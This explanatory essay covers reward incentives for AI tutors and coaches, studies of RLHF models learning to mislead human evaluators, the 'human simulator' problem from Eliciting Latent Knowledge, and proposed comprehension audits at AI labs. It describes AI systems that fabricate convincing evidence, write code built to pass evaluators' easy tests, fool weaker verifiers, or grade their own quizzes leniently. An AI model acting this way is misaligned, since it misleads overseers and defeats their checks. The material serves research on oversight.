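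The pupil in these experiments was a fixed language model, so it could not get bored, forget the conversation overnight or learn anything lasting from it. The researchers did not test the tutors on people. The results are good evidence of how a tutor responds to the reward, but weak evidence of how much its lessons would help a person.

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a tutor for eight qualities at once, including accuracy, asking guiding questions and withholding the solution. Its score for the last of these rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its accuracy score rose slightly. The pupils were also simulated, and the reward came from an AI judge that read the conversations. A tutor trained this way might learn to look like a good teacher to the judge, which is a different shortcut from handing over answers.

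### Testing the pupil on a new problem

A transfer test should remove the benefit of giving away the answer. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, built one into the reward. After the lesson, the simulated pupil attempted a new problem that needed the same method but had different numbers or a different story. The researchers also hid everything the tutor had said, so the pupil could use only what it had written itself. They measured the gain as

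gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

so a gain of 0.25 means that the lesson closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. (When a lesson made the pupil worse, they used the plain difference.) The tutor received a fixed penalty instead of this reward if it stated anything false or handed over the solution. To see what each part of the method did, the researchers trained versions of a small tutor without it:

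| Training method | Gain on a new problem | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| No penalties | 0.23 | 61% |
| Pupil tested on the same problem during training | 0.23 | 47% |

A fourth version, trained without hiding the tutor's words, gave away the solution in only 13% of conversations, but this figure is unreliable because the system cut off 40% of that version's conversations.

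The tutor without penalties gave away the solution about twice as often as the full version, yet its pupils gained almost as much. Macina and colleagues conclude that, with the transfer test, giveaways no longer raised the tutor's reward but did not lower it either, so training did not remove them. Likewise, a quiz that drilling cannot help with would give the payroll coach no reason to start drilling, but a coach that already drills might continue unless the drilling takes time from something useful.

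The comparison is limited because it used one training run of each version, all with the smallest tutor, and because the pupil gained about the same amount whether it worked out a solution or copied one. A human pupil might respond differently.

A low leak rate can also depend heavily on what counts as a giveaway and who judges it. Macina and colleagues counted a conversation as a giveaway if the tutor left only trivial work for the pupil. By this standard, the tutor from the earlier project gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it started from. The problems and judges differed too, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

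Training changed how the largest tutor taught, although teaching methods were not part of the reward. Requests for the pupil to justify a step rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, but the tutor stopped setting independent work. Macina and colleagues attribute this to the length of the lesson. The reward comes after one problem, so practice that helps with later problems is not rewarded. A coach rewarded for the engineer's score on this week's quiz could likewise neglect anything that would help the engineer review changes next year.

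### Wrong answers that people approved

The tutors' rewards came from simulated pupils. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied a related incentive with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which OpenAI used for CriticGPT, a second model predicts people's ratings and supplies the reward.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The models in both tasks were small even by 2024 standards.

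The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated users' preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest of its tests, because the evaluators themselves tended to write two or three simple ones. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers before and after training:

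| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often overall. This wasn't because the evaluators made less effort, since in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

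The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the code often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily find its error.

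These false-approval rates are not exactly q, because the evaluators judged answers rather than taking a comprehension test. But a model rewarded for approval has the same two options as the payroll coach. It can get more approvals by being right more often or by making its wrong answers harder to reject.

### Problems with the training setup

The experiment became a common example of training that accidentally produces misleading behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. In the reading task, the program cut the passages so short that they no longer contained enough text to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The model that supplied the reward never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The program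 also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

Chandna and colleagues retrained a model on the reading task with the chatbot-preference reward, the full passages and a newer language model, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle. They did not retrain the other two models or repeat the human study.

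Wen's group replied that they limited information by design, because real evaluators can't check everything. That is a reasonable defence of the reward, since a busy reviewer may well judge the payroll agent's report without opening the code, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. A model that cannot learn to be right can earn approval only by being persuasive, and the original results are better evidence about that kind of model than about RLHF in general.

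The problem could persist even if accuracy improved. Suppose training reduces the number of wrong answers from 51 to 28 in every 100, as in Chandna and colleagues' rerun, but also makes people approve 70% of the wrong ones instead of 47%, as in the original study. People would then approve about 20 wrong answers instead of 24, a slight improvement overall, but they would be more likely to miss each remaining error. Nobody has measured whether the corrected training has this effect.

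### Help that makes reviewers more confident

Help from an assistant can also make people more confident in their judgments without making those judgments more accurate, even when nobody has trained the assistant to win approval. A confident overseer is more likely to stop checking.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 people 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. That group answered 73% of questions correctly on average, and the others 74%. Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong.

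Some of the guidance was poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten people who had no AI help also averaged 73%, and the best two outscored everyone in the main experiment. Better guidance might have helped, but participants who had already seen a plausible answer may have given too much weight to whatever supported it.

An interface can have a similar effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company check answers that an AI agent had found on the web. Each person used the agent's ordinary log for some tasks and a new display for others. The new display listed the task's requirements, put green ticks beside those the agent had met, and stated the agent's assumptions.

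Accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two answers out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.82 out of seven compared with 3.64 for the log. The ticks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement still got a tick if the agent had wrongly counted it as met. The study was too small to measure the effect precisely, and the new display did help participants find errors faster.

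Two other experiments had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that people who classified news articles became more confident with AI help whether or not the AI agreed with the reference labels.

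*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of help for people judging whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from news articles. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. People who read an AI-written explanation caught fewer of the errors than people who searched the article themselves, but remained confident. People who saw three relevant passages from the article judged about as accurately as those with the full text, and worked faster. The explaining model was asked to justify each answer, so its explanations usually supported the wrong answers too. For the payroll change, this suggests showing the engineer the lines that check permissions instead of an argument that the checks exist.

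Some AI help does improve judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing requests that a court rule against someone who has not responded to a claim. Across 204 cases, reviewers were more accurate by 5.3 percentage points when they used the tool. Their confidence rose modestly, in line with accuracy, but the rise in confidence was not statistically significant. The tool pointed reviewers to citations. In one class of serious errors, much of the improvement came from reviewers rejecting more of the requests that should have been rejected.

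### What the system knows and what people would believe

More seriously, an assistant might find the fault in its own work but tell its overseer what the overseer would expect to hear. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how ordinary training might produce this. It describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and trick the camera so that everything looks normal. The system might represent the theft internally even though the people watching see nothing wrong.

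The supervisors want to train a "reporter" that answers questions about what the system knows, but they can reward correct answers only in cases they can judge themselves. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters could do equally well in those cases. The direct translator reports what the system knows, while the human simulator works out and reports what a person who looked at the evidence would believe.

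For the payroll change, the two reporters would answer the question "Is this change safe?" as follows:

| Overnight job | What a reviewer would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks permissions properly | Safe | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Has an obvious missing check | Unsafe | "Unsafe" | "Unsafe" |
| Has a missing check that reviewers overlook | Safe | "Unsafe" | "Safe" |

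Training on only the first two kinds of case cannot distinguish between the reporters. If the training data also contains cases of the third kind that reviewers have mistakenly labeled "safe", the human simulator will score better. The supervisors can correct mistakes they discover, but a human simulator would do worst on the ones they never discover.

Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies, such as more careful labelling or a preference for simpler reporters, and for each one they describe a situation in which it could fail. They want a method that works even in the worst case. They do not show that real systems become human simulators, and a system might instead learn direct translation because it is easier.

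An AI coach could have the same problem with an examiner. Suppose the official answer to a quiz question is that the overnight job checks permissions, but the coach has found that it does not. A coach rewarded when engineers pass would get the most reward by teaching the official answer. The engineer would then pass by repeating the examiner's mistake, and a better coach would spread that mistake more efficiently.

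In Wen and colleagues' study, the reading model usually had too little of the passage to know the right answer, and it learned to argue without that knowledge. The results are sometimes taken as a sign that models already hide what they know, but showing that would require evidence that a model had the correct answer and gave another because people would prefer it.

### When teaching is the best way to get passes

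The incentive to drill disappears if drilling can't raise q. Suppose the payroll quiz uses new questions each time, engineers take it without help, and nobody can do much better than a 10% pass rate without understanding the change. With p = 0.9, teaching ten more engineers adds eight passes, and drilling adds none. A coach rewarded for passes would have a strong reason to teach, and a more capable coach would probably teach better. A better test can therefore improve the coach as well as make a pass more reliable.

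Training can also make an AI system's work easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller model to judge them. The large model earned rewards for getting the small model to accept correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover, and wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. The researchers then retrained the small model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process, so that tricks that had worked once became less likely to work again.

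People with limited time then checked the solutions, and they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but its solutions were harder to check. An employer might accept a somewhat less accurate coding agent if its engineers could catch more of the remaining mistakes.

The experiment also gives some support to the pessimistic case. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so training against a small model also produced wrong answers that fooled people more often. The difference between the two provers was their reward, which the researchers could set correctly because they knew the answer to every problem, whereas a company reviewing new code doesn't already know whether the code is correct.

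Other experiments suggest that trained assistants can help real people. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a chess tutor trained using a model of how students respond to advice. In a human study, it did better on three measures than a version trained with GPT-5.4 simulating the student. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm chose practice problems for high-school students learning Python, based on their code edits and chatbot conversations. The students appear to have gained because they engaged more with the practice. Choosing the next problem is a safer task for an assistant rewarded for its users' success, because it doesn't let the assistant supply the answer.

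### Evidence and conjecture

The argument that a capable assistant would get its overseer through a test without teaching them depends on several claims, and the evidence for them differs:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A reward for passes can favour drilling over teaching | Follows from the arithmetic, if drilling can raise q |
| AI tutors rewarded for success give away more answers | Experiments with simulated pupils |
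| Training for approval can make people accept more wrong answers | One human study, with a training setup that encouraged persuasion |
| Help can raise confidence without accuracy | Several human studies, with assistants that nobody had trained to do this |
| A system will say what people would believe when it knows otherwise | A theoretical argument |
| An assistant rewarded for overseers' passes will mostly drill them | Conjecture |

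None of these experiments trained an assistant on whether human overseers passed a comprehension test. To test the last claim, researchers could train one coach on quiz passes and another on transfer test results, then give each to a separate group of engineers. If both groups did equally well on the quiz but the first found fewer faults in unfamiliar code, the reward for passes would probably be the cause. A third group with no coach would show whether either coach had taught anything.

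More capable assistants could change the result in either direction. They could explain code more clearly and notice what an engineer had misunderstood, but they could also predict quiz questions more accurately and write answers that were easier to memorise. The arithmetic shows which ability the reward would favour at a given u, p and q, but not which would improve faster.

### If the assistant writes or grades the test

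The incentives become much worse if the same assistant also controls the test. If it writes the quiz, it can ask only about points it has just explained, or include wrong options that nobody would believe. If it grades the quiz, it can accept vague answers. Either approach could raise both p and q, making the test easier for everyone to pass.

Suppose engineers who understand a change pass the quiz with probability p, and those who don't pass with probability q. Raising both probabilities by ten percentage points adds ten passes per 100 engineers, however many understand the change. Teaching ten more of them adds ten passes only if the quiz is perfect, with p = 1 and q = 0. Ten points of leniency therefore raise the pass rate at least as much as teaching another ten percent of the engineers, and take none of their time. If the coach raised p and q as far as possible, everyone would pass,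 and a pass would give no information about who understands the change.

The company could use one assistant as the coach and another to write the quiz, but they may share weaknesses if they are built from the same model. The coach might easily predict the quiz questions because it would have written similar ones. Using an assistant from another developer for one of the jobs would reduce this risk.

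The company could also reward the two assistants differently. It could reward the coach based on a transfer test that the coach never sees, with a check for giveaways like the one in leakage-adjusted scoring. It could reward the quiz writer for questions that separate engineers who understand from those who don't, which means raising p − q instead of the pass rate. To calculate the quiz writer's reward, the company would first need another way to find out who understands, such as having a senior engineer question a sample of colleagues with the code open.

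## Comprehension audits proposed for AI laboratories

In October 2026, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research, such as a new training method. If those people couldn't explain the research, they would have to stop developing it, and the laboratory would have to hold back every release that depends on it. A flaw in such research can end up inside a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and expensive to remove.

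### Signs that people have stopped reading

Bodkin and colleagues expect AI systems to produce more work than people can read long before they produce work that no expert could follow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Selsam admitting to barely looking at raw code. These remarks come from a few people, so they can't show how common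 the problem is.

Bodkin and colleagues analysed merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines of the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on changes with no detectable AI use and 1.44 on changes with detectable AI use.

Most of this fall comes from longer pull requests. The average reviewed pull request without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while its comments fell from roughly 1.4 to 1.1. Reviewers may be spreading their attention over more code, as Bodkin and colleagues fear. But the line counts include automatically generated files, which may need little attention, and the comment counts exclude those from AI reviewers, which may catch simple problems first.

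People reviewed just under 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, about the same share as in 2024. The share fell most clearly among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half to 20%. Some of that decline comes from new projects entering the data, since the share was 44% in projects that were active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures only as clues about where to look.

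### Learning a programming library with AI help

An experiment provides more direct evidence that AI help can reduce understanding. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the two tasks and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and explaining the library's main concepts.

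The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly wider gap. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, perhaps because the programmers without AI had more practice fixing errors. They made a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

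Scores within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
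| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been better programmers to begin with. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged some to delegate to the assistant. Staff at an AI laboratory have months to learn their own systems, so the experiment can't show how many of them would fail an audit.

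### How an audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution as a meaningful unit of research for which a person or team is responsible, even if it consists of hundreds of code changes by AI agents. An audit of one contribution would go as follows:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge spend time at the laboratory learning its systems.
2. They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or shows signs of poor review.
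3. They study the contribution without telling the people responsible.
4. They call a meeting at short notice. The laboratory proposes who should attend, and the auditors check this against the project's history and can require others to come.
5. For up to about 90 minutes, the contributors answer questions aloud. They may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
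6. The auditors grade the team's understanding and write a report, which the team can ask them to correct.

Comprehension audits require unusual access to a company's work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees anyway, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving evaluators this kind of access, but neither has agreed to let them test what staff understand.

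Researchers cannot fully explain why large AI models behave as they do, so the audit requires different depths of understanding for different matters:

| Tier | Matters covered | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team worked | A thorough grasp |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good familiarity and proper care |
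| Limited | The inner workings of AI models, root causes of their behaviour | No more than the field in general knows |

To pass, a team needs at least one person who can answer adequately on each important aspect. A team with a gap in a less important area passes conditionally and gets a deadline for closing it. A team with even one critical gap fails. An executive then becomes responsible for the remedy, and the restrictions stay in place until the auditors confirm that the team understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

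A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions remain in force during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a new meeting would give the team more time to study. If a team does not meet the auditors in time, the laboratory must hold back dependent releases until the team has met them.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate a failing result with a fictional team whose program tries many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody at the meeting knows whether one ever has. Like a payroll engineer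 who repeats an agent's report about a permission check that doesn't exist, the leader has described a safeguard that isn't in the code.

In another fictional case, an engineer has left an odd test result out of a report and can't justify the omission. The team still passes, because the engineer can describe the anomaly and its possible causes. Bodkin and colleagues want to fail teams for not understanding their work, but not for poor scientific judgment, so that teams have less reason to hide mistakes. Auditors may find the two hard to tell apart, since under the marking scheme teams also fail if they can't explain how they made a key decision.

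### Safeguards against false passes

Bodkin and colleagues had not piloted the audits when they published the proposal, and no laboratory appears to have announced a pilot by early December 2026. Several of their safeguards address false passes seen in other tests:

| False pass | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cramming | Short notice, after the auditors have prepared in secret | No test in the proposal |
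| Rehearsed answers | Oral follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers | A fictional example |
| AI-supplied answers | A live meeting with a ban on AI answers | Related evidence from Shen and Tamkin's pilots |
| Lenient auditors | Outside auditors, rotation and a review board | No test in the proposal |

Shen and Tamkin found that banning AI use is weak protection on its own. In their first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In their second, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. They then recruited from a different platform, where they could record participants' screens, and saw no forbidden use. Because they changed the participants and the monitoring at the same time, recording may not fully explain the improvement. A live meeting should make hidden help harder to use, but someone attending by video could still read answers from another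 screen.

Bodkin and colleagues say the notice should be too short for contributors to make up for what they don't understand, but they don't give a length. The right length depends on the size of the contribution. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants learned enough about an unfamiliar library in under half an hour to score 65% or more. A day's notice might therefore be enough to cram for a small component, though probably not for a system built from hundreds of code changes.

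Oral questioning exposed some authors Shah interviewed about their papers, but Shah did not compare follow-up questions with a fixed list of questions. The usefulness of follow-up questions also depends heavily on the questioner. In the fictional example of a failed audit, the leader's answer sounded reasonable, and an auditor who had not studied the code might have moved on.

Auditors may be lenient if they depend on the laboratory for income or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a law that required audits and stopped laboratories from choosing their auditors. In their planned pilot, two auditors would grade each team separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. This would show whether the marking scheme is clear, but it would not reveal leniency if both auditors were equally lenient.

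Bodkin and colleagues also hope to reduce the temptation to cheat by protecting individuals from punishment. But a failing result would still delay a release and create work for an executive, so managers would have reason to coach their teams. Similar pressure contributed to the sharing of exam answers at audit firms.

The pilot alone could not show whether audits catch teams that don't understand their work. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding few gaps could mean either that staff understand their work well or that auditors missed the gaps. Auditors could investigate this by adapting the comparison that Payan and colleagues used for their exam. They would question two teams without knowing which was which: the team that built a component and a team of similar engineers who had studied it for one evening with an AI tutor. The second team's pass rate would give a rough upper estimate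 of q, since some of those engineers might have learned how the component works.

### How many audits to hold

A laboratory could not audit every contribution, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to find at least one failure. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance that all 17 pass is 0.75^17, or less than 1%.

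This calculation assumes that every team that should fail does fail. Let f be the share of contributions whose teams don't understand them, q the pass rate of those teams, and n the number of audits. Then

chance of at least one correct fail = 1 − (1 − f(1 − q))^n

If half of the teams that should fail pass anyway, only 12.5% of audits end in a correct fail, and 17 audits find at least one with about 90% probability instead of 99%. Getting back to 99% takes 35:

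| Contributions that should fail | Audits for 99%, no false passes | Audits for 99%, half pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 182 |
| 10% | 44 | 90 |
| 25% | 17 | 35 |

The extra audits would take a lot of auditors' time. Bodkin and colleagues expect two full-time auditors to complete about two audits a week, so 17 audits would take about two months and 35 would take about four. Their pilot would need at least 22 audits to have a 90% chance of finding a failure if 10% of contributions should fail. If half of the contributions that should fail pass anyway, the chance with 22 audits drops to 68%.

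Adding audits helps much less when the same auditors repeat their mistakes. Suppose half of all auditing teams pass everything and the other half catch every failure. On average, half of the contributions that should fail will pass. But a laboratory that uses only one team has about a 50% chance of finding any failure, however many audits it holds. Rotating auditors would therefore help more than having a lenient team do more audits.

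Auditors can also fail teams that do understand their work. If they did so 5% of the time, 17 audits at a laboratory where every team understood its work would have a 58% chance of producing at least one fail. A single fail is therefore weak evidence of widespread ignorance, but it is a reason to look more closely, which is how Bodkin and colleagues intend to use it.

A clean record also wouldn't prove that staff understand their work. If 16% of contributions should fail, there is about a 5% chance that 17 accurate random audits would find no failures. If audits miss half of the failures, the chance is about the same when 32% should fail. Auditing suspicious work is more likely to find failures but can't show how common they are, so Bodkin and colleagues want laboratories to report those results separately from the random ones. They also require auditors to carry out every randomly chosen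 audit, even if the paperwork looks reassuring.

### Group answers

A team can pass even if none of its members understands the whole contribution. Suppose a contribution has ten important aspects, and each of five team members independently has a 50% chance of understanding each aspect. The team has a 73% chance of covering all ten, but any particular member has only about a 0.1% chance of understanding them all.

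Bodkin and colleagues reply that people build AI systems together, so it is unreasonable to expect one person to answer for everything. Judging the team as a whole is fair when deciding whether a laboratory understands a system well enough to release it. It gives less assurance about everyday approvals, because the person who approves a change may not be the one who understands it. Faults can also arise where two people's areas meet. At the payroll company, one engineer might know how permissions work and another how jobs restart, while neither knows whether a restarted job checks permissions again. Auditors could ask about such connections, and ask colleagues to answer before the team's main expert does.

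The group can also lose knowledge when someone leaves. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving people who extend a departed colleague's work about two months to regain that knowledge. If they haven't regained it by then, they must stop contributing. During those two months, the team could keep changing a system that nobody fully understands.

### Auditors who rely on AI

The auditors face the same large volume of material as the staff. Bodkin and colleagues would let them use AI to find and learn about the work, as long as they can conduct the meeting and justify their grades from their own knowledge. The review board would watch for auditors who rely on AI too much.

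A recent investigation suggests how hard this could be. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them. According to Hall and Thompson, the investigators still had doubts about whether the AI was telling them the truth.

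An auditor who relies on a faulty AI summary could ask good questions but accept wrong answers. In the fictional failed audit, the leader's claim that the program excludes unfinished runs would have matched a summary that made the same mistake. The risk is greater if the auditor's assistant and the team's coding agent use the same model. Auditors could protect themselves by tracing a few critical paths through the code without AI before the meeting.

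### Understanding gained after approval

Bodkin and colleagues want to know what contributors understood when they approved the work. They ask contributors to disclose anything they learned later, and have auditors look for evidence in old design documents and decision records. But a contributor may not remember when they learned something, and an AI system may have written the documents. Someone who understood the work at the time but has since forgotten it can also look much like someone who never understood it.

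For a decision about one release, it may be enough for a team to understand its code only just before the audit. If the team studies the code the night before and finds a fault, the laboratory is safer. But when audited teams prepare this way, the random sample no longer measures how well other teams understand their work. Suppose a laboratory completes 1,000 contributions and audits 17 of them, and every audited team learns its work just before the audit. All 17 would pass, but the laboratory still wouldn't know whether the other 983 contributions were understood by the teams that made them.

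Expecting an audit might encourage people to understand their work from the start. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But the effect could be weak if each contribution has only a 1.7% chance of an audit and individuals face no penalty for failing. Auditing critical work more often would give people more reason to prepare early, provided they couldn't predict exactly which contributions the auditors would choose.

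### Whether AI review could replace human understanding

Some researchers would rather have AI systems check AI-written work than ask people to keep up with it. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of them. That is a real advantage, since the company's engineers had missed them all. But because the comparison includes only those bugs, it doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people normally catch Claude would miss. The company also does not report how often Claude raised false alarms in this test.

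Bodkin and colleagues support AI review as an addition to human understanding, but say that nobody has shown it to be sufficient by itself and that even groups working on fully automated AI research describe safety as an unsolved problem. Someone also has to understand the code in the software that monitors AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues would accept a system without human oversight only if its developer had a strong safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. Until then, they endorse a 2024 statement by an international group of scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval without understanding does not meet that condition.

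Another objection is that people can direct research without understanding the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people at the company still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. A research director has never needed to read every line. But in the fictional case, a few lines of code determined which model other teams received, and the leader's explanation of the design did not help anyone find the fault, so at least one person needed to know what those lines did.

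People's ability to understand the work they oversee may also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. They want developers to design agents that help people stay engaged, and employers to rotate oversight duties and preserve staff's skills, though someone who favours AI review could take the same argument as a reason to stop depending on people. An audit can show that a team no longer understands its work, but the team will also need time to read the code, which may mean letting the agents produce less of it.
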